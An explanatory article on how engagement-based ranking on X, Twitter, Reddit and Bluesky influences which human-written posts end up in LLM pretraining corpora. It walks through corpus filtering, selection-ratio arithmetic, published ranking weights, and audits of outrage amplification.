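# How engagement ranking shaped which human text reaches AI training data

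## From a post to a training corpus

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of one, in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of existing text from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains that accurate probabilities require very large collections of text because most sequences of even three or four words are rare. Only the internet, with its blog posts, comments, digitized books and Wikipedia articles, could supply collections that large.

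Such a collection is a training corpus. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts the contents of general-purpose corpora into eight kinds: webpages, language texts, books, academic material, code, parallel translations, social media and encyclopedias. Webpages are the most common. As an example of current scale, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized model, gives a total of 20.7 trillion tokens, including web pages collected as late as October 2025.

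People read much of that web text before any model trained on it, and on many sites software helped decide how many people saw it. Social platforms rank posts by the reactions they draw. If outraged or overconfident posts draw more reactions, they might make up a larger share of a web corpus than of what people originally wrote, and a model trained on that corpus might learn to write the same way. But several other steps determine whether a post that succeeds in a feed ends up in a corpus, and any of them can strengthen, cancel or reverse this effect.

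### Feeds and crawlers

A feed is the list of posts a platform shows a user. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows. A ranked feed orders posts by a score. Formulas differ, but on most large platforms the score is mainly a prediction of engagement, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Arvind Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Platforms like such scores because every post they show produces one, whereas nobody can measure how a single post affects a user's long-term satisfaction. Sites such as Reddit rank by votes instead, and give each post a vote score, or karma, equal to its upvotes minus its downvotes. The term engagement ranking covers both practices.

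The order matters because people don't read to the end. Narayanan cites Instagram's figure that in 2016, before it ranked its feed, users saw only 30% of the posts in it. Chronological and ranked feeds therefore both determine which posts people see, and neither is neutral. A chronological feed tends to favour accounts that already have a large reach.

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. Site owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers may fetch, but *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the internet standard for these files, describes the rules as requests, not access control. Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs the crawler that matters most for open corpora and publishes a new snapshot of the public web about once a month. Its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. According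 to Common Crawl, a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

A crawler of this kind requests public web addresses rather than scrolling through anyone's personal feed. Ranking can therefore shape a crawl only indirectly, through what people see and then link to, copy, delete or imitate, and through public "top posts" pages, which a crawler can fetch like any other page.

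### Seven stages

After someone writes a post, a platform ranks it, which roughly determines how many people see it. The post may later disappear because its author deletes it, a moderator removes it, or the whole site shuts down. While it is online, other pages may link to it and a crawler may fetch it. Corpus builders then filter the crawled pages, discarding spam, duplicates and pages that score badly on some measure of quality. Finally, they weight what remains by deciding how many times each kind of text should appear in the mix that the model trains on.

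*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model and gives figures for the last part of this path. Its builders started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. They filtered these by blocked addresses, length, odd symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated documents, reduced this to 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix, where they supplied 76% of the tokens.

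The fall is less severe than it looks, because the same pages appear in many snapshots. In Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 0.7 billion of 2.14 billion pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited. In *CuraWeb* (2026), which draws on twelve years of snapshots, removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only about 5% of those.

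Weighting can change a corpus as much as filtering, without deleting anything. The *Olmo 3* team sorted web pages by topic and quality score, then set the number of copies for each group. In one example curve, the bottom 40% of pages by quality drop out and the top 5% appear seven times each. The team also selected topic proportions by training many small models on different mixes and comparing their test results. The chosen mix gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software. The team wasn't trying to change the tone, but if political pages contain more angry writing, a mix that favours software documentation will reduce the share of it.

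Some corpora start from web data that other teams have already filtered, rather than from the raw crawl. *OPEN-1B* (2026) takes about 80% of its roughly 450 billion tokens from web data, much of it from such collections, and so inherits those teams' choices. Its builders also kept the overlap between two of the collections, so a page that passed both teams' filters can appear twice.

### The selection ratio

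Counts like these give the overall chance that a document passes a stage, but not whether outraged documents pass more often than calm ones. For that we need a selection ratio, which is the chance that text with a given trait passes a stage divided by the chance that text without the trait does. If the ratio is above 1, the trait is more common after the stage than before it, and if the ratio is below 1, it is less common. A ratio of 1 means the stage doesn't change how common the trait is.

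Ratios combine neatly if one works with odds instead of percentages. The odds of a trait are the number of texts with it divided by the number without it, so a share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose N outraged texts and M other texts enter a stage, and fractions a and b of them pass. Then aN outraged texts and bM others come out, and the new odds are

aN / bM = (N / M) × (a / b)

which is the old odds times the selection ratio. Repeating the step for every stage gives

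final odds = initial odds × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are the selection ratios of the stages in order. This is arithmetic, with no assumption about how platforms or filters work.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Outraged posts make up 10% of what people write. Their ratio relative to other posts is 2 for ranking, 0.8 for staying online, 1.2 for linking, 0.3 for a quality filter, and 1 for both fetching and weighting.

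| Stage (invented numbers) | Selection ratio | Odds afterwards | Outraged share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written | – | 0.111 | 10% |
| Ranked | 2 | 0.222 | 18.2% |
| Kept online | 0.8 | 0.178 | 15.1% |
| Linked | 1.2 | 0.213 | 17.6% |
| Filtered | 0.3 | 0.064 | 6.0% |

A skew at one stage, however well measured, is not enough to determine the skew in the corpus. Ranking nearly doubles the share of outrage in the feed, yet the corpus ends up with a smaller share than people originally wrote. Conversely, a filter with a ratio of 0.3 lowers the odds, but if the earlier ratios had multiplied to 5, the odds in the corpus would still be 1.5 times the odds at the start.

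The identity holds only if each ratio describes texts that passed the earlier stages, and studies often don't measure the ratios that way. Suppose outraged posts collect links twice as often as calm posts across a platform, only because twice as many of them get seen. Among posts that get seen, the linking ratio is 1. Multiplying a ranking ratio of 2 by the platform-wide linking ratio of 2 would count the same advantage twice.

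Ranking is also hard to fit into this scheme because a low-ranked post stays online, where a crawler may find it. One can define "passing" as reaching some number of readers, but then the ratio depends on the number chosen, and reach is very uneven. Narayanan suggests that a post only 10% more engaging than another could get a hundred times its reach. The alternative is to keep the same formula but treat views as weights, like copies in a training mix, and compare the average for texts with the trait against the average for texts without it.

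Manuals, shop pages and encyclopedia articles mostly get into the corpus without passing through a feed, so they need a separate calculation. If such texts made up half of the documents in the invented corpus, and 1% of them were outraged, the overall share of outraged documents would fall from 6% to 3.5%. The table also counts documents, while models train on tokens. If outraged posts are half as long as other documents, the odds of outrage are 0.032 by token, half the 0.064 by document.

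### Outrage, certainty and performance

People who worry about engagement ranking tend to have several faults in mind. A stage between the post and the training corpus can make one fault more common and another less common, so three of them need separate treatment.

Outrage is anger at a perceived wrong, usually with somebody to blame. A simple way to measure it is to count words from a list of moral and emotional terms. A better way is to have people label a few thousand posts and train a classifier on their labels. Toxicity scores differ from both measures because they respond to insults and obscenity, so they can be high for an obscene joke that contains no outrage and low for an outraged but polite denunciation.

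Certainty is how firmly a text states its claims. Researchers can measure it by counting hedges ("perhaps", "may", "in some cases") against boosters ("clearly", "always", "without question"), or by asking raters how sure the writer sounds. Overconfidence is harder to measure because it means more certainty than the evidence supports, so somebody has to check whether the claims are true. An encyclopedia entry on the boiling point of water, for example, has no hedges but isn't overconfident. A filter that removes outrage could easily leave certainty alone or even favour it, because textbooks also state their claims firmly.

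The last candidate is the performative register, meaning text written mainly to draw a reaction from an audience, such as clickbait or a staged personal anecdote that ends with a lesson. A register is a variety of language that belongs to a situation, such as a news report, a how-to guide or a forum discussion. Linguists can already sort web text by register at scale. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) applies an automatic classifier with nine main registers to a large English web collection. It labels about 695 billion tokens as informational description, 545 billion as narrative (news and blogs), 416 billion as opinion and 314 billion as interactive discussion, and a document can carry several labels or none.

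But none of the nine registers is performative. Clickbait would be spread across narrative, opinion and the commercial category that Myntti and colleagues call informational persuasion. A researcher would have to train a new classifier on surface signs, such as headlines that leave out the main fact, direct appeals for comments, and a line break after every sentence. These signs are indirect evidence, because the definition depends on the writer's purpose, and a sincere anecdote can look just like a staged one.

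All these classifiers make errors, and if the error rates are the same before and after a stage, they pull the measured ratio towards 1. In the invented example, the true share of outrage falls from 10% to 6%. A classifier that catches 80% of outraged texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would report a fall from 12.5% to 9.5%. The true ratio for the four stages together is 0.58, but the measured one would be about 0.74. A study with a mediocre classifier will therefore tend to understate any skew. If the classifier was trained on short posts and then has to judge long articles, the error rates won't be equal, and the bias could go either way.

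### Selection and changed writing

Besides selecting among existing texts, ranking can change what people write. Narayanan gives the example of American politicians who became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. In the formula, this changes the initial odds, while the selection ratios may stay the same. If writers in the invented example respond to ranking by raising the outraged share of new posts from 10% to 15%, the same four stages produce a corpus with 9.2% outrage instead of 6%.

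To measure selection, a researcher follows a fixed set of texts and records which ones pass. To measure changed writing, the researcher follows the same writers over time, ideally across a change in the ranking rules that affected only some of them. Comparing popular posts from 2010 with popular posts from 2020 mixes both effects with everything else that happened in those years. Someone repairing a corpus can undo selection by sampling more low-ranked posts, if they are still online, but can't recover the calmer posts that people would have written for a different audience.

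## How feeds and votes rank text

X ranks posts by predicted reactions, and Reddit's classic ordering uses votes. Both companies have published enough of their code for outsiders to work through the arithmetic.

### Predicted engagement

A platform can't run a large model on every new post for every user. In its 2023 description of the "For You" feed, Twitter reported roughly 500 million posts a day. For each feed request, the software first retrieved about 1,500 candidate posts. On average, half came from accounts the user followed, with more posts from authors the user seemed likely to interact with. To find posts by strangers, the software used reactions from accounts the user followed and popularity within the user's communities. It had computed about 145,000 communities across the platform. A stranger's post with no reactions yet was unlikely to be retrieved by either method.

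Next, a neural network with about 48 million parameters estimated ten probabilities for each candidate, including the chance that this user would like the post, retweet it or reply to it. The network learned these from a continuous stream of past interactions. The software then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

where p₁ to p₁₀ are the probabilities and w₁ to w₁₀ the weights. Posts with higher scores went nearer the top. The network doesn't learn the weights. Twitter stored them outside the main code because it needed to adjust them often. Narayanan, in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major platform had published such a formula before.

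In the first published version of Twitter's recommendation algorithm, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). Twitter soon halved that ratio. The table below applies the revised weights to two invented posts, a photo that many people would like and a question that many would answer. The positive weights come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and the negative ones come from PostEverywhere, a social media tool vendor that cites Twitter's documentation.

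| Reaction | Weight (2023) | Photo: chance → points | Question: chance → points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% → 0.010 | 1% → 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% → 0.054 | 2% → 0.270 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% → 0.075 | 0.4% → 0.300 |
| Negative feedback, such as "show less often" | −74 | 0.1% → −0.074 | 0.1% → −0.074 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% → −0.037 | 0.01% → −0.037 |
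| Score | | 0.078 | 0.489 |

The question scores about six times as high as the photo, even though it is expected to get fewer than half as many likes. But its score would fall to zero if the predicted chance of a report rose from 0.01% to 0.14%, or one viewer in 700. The table leaves out video viewing, which had a weight of only 0.005, and several kinds of click, which had weights of up to 12.

A reply has 27 times the weight of a like, but each weight is multiplied by the probability of that action, and likes are much more common than replies. For the photo, likes and replies therefore add almost the same number of points. Doubling a post's score doesn't necessarily double its audience. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan points out that only Twitter could know how much extra reach this gave them.

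Facebook had made a similar choice in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". In a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes the resulting target as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on how the two people interacting were connected.

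Both companies therefore gave large weights to reactions that consist of new text. This has a side effect for web corpora. A post that draws replies rises in the feed and draws more replies, and a crawler can fetch the whole thread if the page is public.

### What X has published since

Twitter, now called X, has replaced the 2023 system. PPC Land (2026) dates the first release of the new code to 20 January 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a description with a later version in May. According to that description, reactions are predicted by a single model called Phoenix, a transformer, which is the kind of neural network behind most language models. The final score is still a weighted combination of the predictions. Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) that X added the working weights on 13 August.

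JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August code, counts about sixty predicted reactions. A like still has a weight of 0.5. A reply has a weight of 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. Some users repeated the exchange-rate mistake by dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes.

The August formula also includes viewing time. Each second a user is predicted to spend on a post adds 0.004 to its score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of such a term, because people linger over trashy posts that they would never share.

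The reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X made the change because angry replies were pushing up ragebait. Bier called it a "15x boost", but the code that JOPR describes adds 15 to the old weight, making it four times as large.

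Several multipliers then adjust the summed score. An author's second post in a batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. None of these multipliers depends on the post's wording, so two people could publish the same sentence at the same moment and get different scores because of who follows them and how often they post.

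### Reddit's "hot" formula

Ranking by votes needs no predictions. Until 2017 Reddit kept a public copy of its code, and Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, takes from it the formula for the "hot" ordering:

score = sign(v) × log₁₀(max(|v|, 1)) − a / 45,000

Here v is the vote score and a is the post's age in seconds. The logarithm rises by one whenever the vote score grows tenfold, and the second term falls by one every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. To rank level with a newer post, a post that is 12.5 hours older therefore needs ten times the vote score, and one that is h hours older needs 10^(h/12.5) times the vote score.

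| Head start of the newer post | Votes the older post needs, relative to the newer one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1.2 times |
| 3 hours 46 minutes | 2 times |
| 6 hours | 3 times |
| 12.5 hours | 10 times |
| 24 hours | 83 times |

A two-hour-old post with a vote score of 40 would rank above a ten-hour-old post with a vote score of 150. The newer post's ranking value is 1.602 − 0.16 = 1.44, and the older post's is 2.176 − 0.8 = 1.38. The older post would need a vote score of 175 to pass the newer one.

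The logarithm also makes early votes count far more than late ones. When a post goes from one net vote to two, its score rises as much as if the post had become 3 hours and 46 minutes younger. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 raises the score only as much as making the post about 20 seconds younger. A new post's position therefore depends heavily on the first few people who happen to see it.

In the period that Moehring studied, Reddit sorted posts by "hot" by default, both on the page of each community (a subreddit) and on the Home feed, which combines the communities a user has joined. In 2018 Reddit changed the Home default to "Best". Users could also sort by newest, vote score alone, recent momentum or controversy. Vote scores from different years therefore come from audiences who saw posts in different orders, so they may not be comparable.

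### From position to reactions

Highly ranked posts get more reactions, but this doesn't show that rank matters, since good posts would get more reactions in any position. Moehring used Reddit's ranking formula to separate the effect of position from that of quality. When two neighbouring posts have nearly equal "hot" scores, a tiny difference determines which one appears first. Posts that narrowly outscore their neighbours should resemble those that narrowly fall short in every way except position, so a difference in comments between the two groups measures the effect of position.

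Moehring collected about 31,000 archived snapshots of Reddit's news communities from the Internet Archive, recalculated the scores, and counted the comments each post received in the next 20 minutes. Reddit adds random noise to the vote counts it displays, which makes the order of the closest pairs unreliable, so Moehring left those pairs out. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments by 43.6%, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 9% to 89%. A simple comparison that ignores differences between the posts would have put the increase at about 144%, so much of the apparent benefit came from posts that would have done well anyway.

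The effect shrinks further down the page. Moving from third to second adds about 27% more comments, and moving from eleventh to tenth about 8%. Multiplying the estimates for each step gives a post in first place about 3.7 times as many comments as it would get in tenth. The "hot" formula counts votes, which Moehring didn't use as an outcome. But position probably affects votes in a similar way, because people have to see a post before they can vote on it.

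*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with a similar result. In it, 585 Reddit users saw screenshots of r/popular, the feed shown to visitors who aren't logged in. Participants saw the same ten posts in different rotated orders and chose up to three that they wanted to read. Posts in places six to ten had about 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same posts at the top. Participants rarely named position as a reason, and they didn't rate the higher posts as more relevant, more trustworthy or better made.

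Moehring also simulated other ranking rules for Reddit's politics community. A personalised ranking that maximised comments showed even more low-credibility publishers to users who usually engaged with them, while users who preferred credible publishers stayed with those. Ranking to maximise comments on credible publishers would have reduced total comments by 5.0%. A compromise between the two goals reduced them by 2.0% and raised the average user's share of comments on credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points. These figures rely on a model of user behaviour, and credibility is a rating of the publisher, not of the article. Still, they suggest that which text rises depends on the ranking formula as well as readers' tastes, because the same readers would have engaged with noticeably different material under a slightly different formula.

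### Small leads that grow

If posts ranked higher get more votes, and those votes raise their rank further, a small early lead can grow by itself. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. It can happen even without ranking if people tend to follow the votes they see.

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether early votes on a comment influence later ones. Their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a social news site where users vote on each other's comments. When each comment was posted, the researchers gave it one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or no vote. The first person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untreated one, and the final ratings of artificially upvoted comments were 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because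 other users responded with extra upvotes. The artificial upvotes raised ratings in discussions of politics, culture and business, but not in those about economics or IT.

Chan and colleagues, in contrast, found that hiding the vote and comment counts made no significant difference to what people picked. The results are compatible because every post on r/popular has already drawn a large response, so the counts hardly help a reader choose among them, whereas the first vote on a new comment is the only sign of how others received it. Visible votes may matter mainly at the start, which is also when the "hot" formula gives each vote the most influence.

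The best-known test of the whole loop is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, who could listen to songs, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences in outcome between worlds couldn't come from the music.

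Downloads were more unequal in the worlds with visible counts than in the independent group, and the winners differed from world to world. The first version of the experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them in one column by number of downloads, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. The best songs, as measured by downloads in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

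The experiment used songs rather than posts, and the participants, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers, had no reason to care about their choices for long. But the researchers could run the process eight times and compare the outcomes, while on a real platform such as Reddit they could observe only one outcome for each post.

Such reversals are partly due to chance. Suppose that 60% of readers would upvote one post, 50% would upvote another, and everyone votes independently. After ten readers each, the weaker post is ahead about 25% of the time. After 100 readers each, it is ahead about 7% of the time, and after 1,000, almost never. A site that starts ranking after ten readers will therefore often send the next thousand readers to the weaker post.

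In *How Algorithmic Popularity Bias Hinders or Promotes Quality* (2018), Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues simulated a market in which each item had a fixed quality. They varied how hard it was for users to explore instead of following popularity. Popularity helped good items rise only within a narrow middle range of that difficulty. Outside that range, following popularity was more likely to hold quality back. An item that few people have seen has a noisy popularity score, and a ranking based on that score can amplify the noise.

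Platforms know about this and have partial remedies. In X's August 2026 code, according to JOPR, one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around fifteenth place in a user's feed. This gives some unknown posts a small trial audience. In 2009, Reddit introduced a comment ordering that uses a cautious estimate of each comment's share of upvotes. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes ranks below one with ten upvotes and one downvote, because a single vote is weak evidence. This reduces the noise from small samples, but it can't remove votes that people cast because they saw other votes.

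### What a vote score measures

Even with a large audience, popularity may have little to do with the text. Narayanan's essay describes a 2016 attempt to use a tweet's content and its author's record to predict how many retweets it would get. The best model explained no more than half of the variation. It was hardly more accurate than a model that used only facts about the author, such as the number of followers and the success of past tweets. Some of the unexplained variation may reflect qualities of the writing that the model couldn't detect, rather than luck.

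Votes also reward text that matches a community's style. *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (Tran and Ostendorf, 2016) built a statistical model of the style of each of eight subreddits from its common words and grammatical patterns. In all eight, discussion threads closer to the local style tended to have higher vote scores, with rank correlations from 0.13 in the fitness community to 0.53 in politics. Threads closer to the community's usual topics did not tend to score higher, and in several communities they tended to score lower. The study included only threads with at least 100 comments, so it can't show whether style helps a new post get noticed. It does suggest that a high score on Reddit partly reflects a match with the subreddit's style, and that a sentence that earns votes in one community might fail in another.

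A vote score is roughly the number of people who saw a post multiplied by the difference between the share who upvoted it and the share who downvoted it. A score of 40 could come from 400 viewers and a net approval of 10%, or from 4,000 viewers and 1%. Public archives of Reddit record the score and the time of posting, but not the number of viewers, so a corpus builder who keeps only high-scoring posts can't tell these cases apart. A researcher who finds more outrage among such posts has the same problem, because outraged posts may be more common in large communities or at busy hours. Comparing posts from the same community and hour removes some of the difference in exposure, but separating the effect of early luck from that of the text takes an experiment or a threshold like Moehring's.

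## Which tones engagement ranking favours

Ranking formulas such as X's contain no term for anger or confidence. Tone affects a post's rank only through the reactions the post draws or a model predicts it will draw. Counts of likes and shares can't show how much of an angry post's success came from readers' tastes and how much from ranking.

Researchers measure the algorithm's effect by comparing what users see with and without ranking. They study readers' own responses on platforms that don't rank by engagement, or in experiments that vary the wording and keep exposure equal. Separating the two matters for training data because readers who respond more to angry text may also link to it more, including on sites where no algorithm predicts their reactions.

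### The audit of 806 Twitter users

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both sets.

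Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author seemed, and whether the tweet was political. For political tweets, they also judged which way it leaned and whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility towards a person or group on the other side. More than half took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

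| Measure | Chronological | Ranked | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's sadness (0 to 4) | 0.29 | 0.38 | +0.22 |
| Author's anxiety (0 to 4) | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.23 |
| Author's happiness (0 to 4) | 1.31 | 1.33 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Share of tweets with out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
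| Reader wants such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Ranking clearly favoured anger, but happiness was still the strongest emotion in the ranked tweets. More than 88% of them contained no hostility towards a political out-group.

The standard deviations describe the spread between participants' average feeds, which is much narrower than the spread between individual tweets. Measured against individual tweets, animosity would rise by about 0.11 standard deviations instead of 0.24. In terms of the selection ratio, the rise from 8.5% to 11.6% multiplies the odds of animosity by 1.4.

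A larger share of political tweets can't fully explain why a ranked feed looks angrier, because the political tweets in the ranked feeds were themselves angrier than those in the chronological ones. Their authors' average anger was 1.13 in the chronological feeds and 1.44 in the ranked ones, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations on the scale for all tweets. About 46% of the ranked political tweets expressed out-group animosity, compared with 38% of the chronological ones.

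Participants liked the algorithm's selection of tweets slightly better overall, but it did not give them the political tweets they wanted. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that this may be because users, especially Democrats, reply to posts they oppose, and the ranking model learns from those replies to show them more such posts. This explanation would fit the large weight that Twitter gave to replies in 2023, but nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

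Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant, made up of the ten tweets the participant most wanted to see out of about twenty collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the participant's own side. Tweets that attacked the other side stayed about as common. Some of the hostility in feeds therefore seems to match what readers choose on reflection, although participants had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement.

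The researchers repeated the analysis with labels from the language model GPT-4 in place of the participants' judgments and got qualitatively similar results. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. Both audits cover only Twitter, at about the same time. The 806 participants in the first audit were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

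The baseline is a bigger problem for this question. The ranked feed could include tweets from strangers, while the chronological feed contained only tweets from accounts that the participant followed. The difference between the feeds therefore reflects both the reordering of tweets from followed accounts and the addition of tweets from strangers. The chronological feed also isn't representative of what people write on Twitter, because participants chose which accounts to follow, perhaps because an earlier ranked feed had shown them.

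### Who gains and who loses

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data, counting accounts instead of tweets. To balance the sample, they matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feeds belonged to conventional news organisations: the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and Fox News. None of the six was in the top ten for the ranked feeds, where political commentators and meme accounts had mostly replaced them. Elon Musk's account, which was first in the chronological feeds, appeared in 94 participants' chronological feeds and 179 participants' ranked feeds.

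Right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking than left-leaning ones, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for posting style, verification status and attention from Musk. Accounts tended to gain if they posted more agitating content and to lose if they posted more political content. This is a correlation between accounts, so something else that agitating accounts do could explain it. Still, the ratings of political tweets also suggest that ranking favoured an agitating tone more than political topics.

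Other data show the same loss for news organisations. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Several hundred also let an extension record the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media. This could change a corpus's register as well as its politics, with fewer news reports and more commentary.

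This experiment is also relevant to the baseline problem. Participants who moved to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, and the evidence suggests that users keep following such accounts after they leave that feed. A chronological feed therefore still reflects past ranking. If ranking had already led people to follow angrier writers, the comparison by Milli and colleagues would understate ranking's total effect.

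Twitter had a cleaner control group, at least at the start. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared this group, nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They defined amplification as the percentage difference in reach between the two groups, so 0% means that ranking made no difference. If 100 in every thousand control users saw a tweet from some group of accounts, and 150 in every thousand users with the ranked feed did, the amplification is 50%.

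From April to August 2020, ranking raised the reach of every major party in the seven countries studied. In six of them, it helped the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking raised the Conservatives' reach 167% above the control level and the Liberals' 43% above it. This increased the Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' by a factor of 1.9.

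For individual politicians, however, party affiliation made no detectable difference to amplification. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each user only once. If two politicians each gain a thousand viewers, their party's reach grows by two thousand if the viewers are all different people, but by only a thousand if they are the same people.

The experiment gives little evidence that ranking favours extremes. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country. The results for news outlets depended on which company's media bias ratings were used. Under AllSides' ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones. Under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the partisan left gained least, at 10.5%, and the other groups differed little, although neutral outlets gained somewhat less.

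These figures measure politics, which is an imperfect guide to tone, since a far-right party can post a calm notice about a meeting and a centrist can post something furious. The figures are also probably too low, because people in the control group still saw what their friends with ranked feeds retweeted, so ranking partly affected what the control group saw too.

### The Bluesky experiment

Outsiders can't change the ranking on X, but Bluesky, a similar network, lets anyone create a custom feed. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used this to run three feeds for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a paper in *Nature*. They randomly assigned each of 2,000 American users to one of the feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

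The engagement feed took the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and the past week, and picked those most similar to posts the participant had liked. The control feed was chronological. In the third feed, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", political posts lost points if a classifier rated them as toxic or if their author had posted more than five times in a day. Political posts that made reasoned arguments gained points.

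Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content the most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that these were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, gives a rise of 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers to outrage alone.

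Percentages like these aren't selection ratios. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts in the study were political. If political posts made up 25% of a chronological feed, a 57.3% rise would bring their share to 39% and multiply the odds of a post being political by 1.9.

This experiment has an advantage over the Twitter audits for studying corpora because the researchers could compare ranked posts with roughly what people had written on Bluesky, not only with what a user's chosen accounts had written. They also sampled about 100,000 posts a day from the stream of everything published on the site, and their chronological feed closely matched the mix in that sample. The comparison is approximate because they had first removed spam, hate speech, sexual content and posts in other languages.

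The effect doubled after the election, although the researchers hadn't planned a different formula for November. The posts and the users' reactions changed, and the same kind of ranking then favoured outrage more strongly. A selection ratio from one month therefore can't represent the fifteen or more years of social media posts that a crawler might find.

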